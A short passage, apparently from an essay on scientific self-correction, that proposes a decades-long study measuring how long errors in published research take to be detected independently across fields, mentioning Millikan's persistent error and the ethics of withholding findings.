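Nobody appears to have measured detection times systematically across fields. Replication projects show how many results fail, but not how long the errors would have lasted without them. Researchers could draw a random sample of claims from each field in a given year, test them all without publishing the results, and record when other scientists found the errors independently. The study would have to run for decades to include errors as persistent as Millikan's, and the researchers would have to decide whether to withhold important errors they had found.
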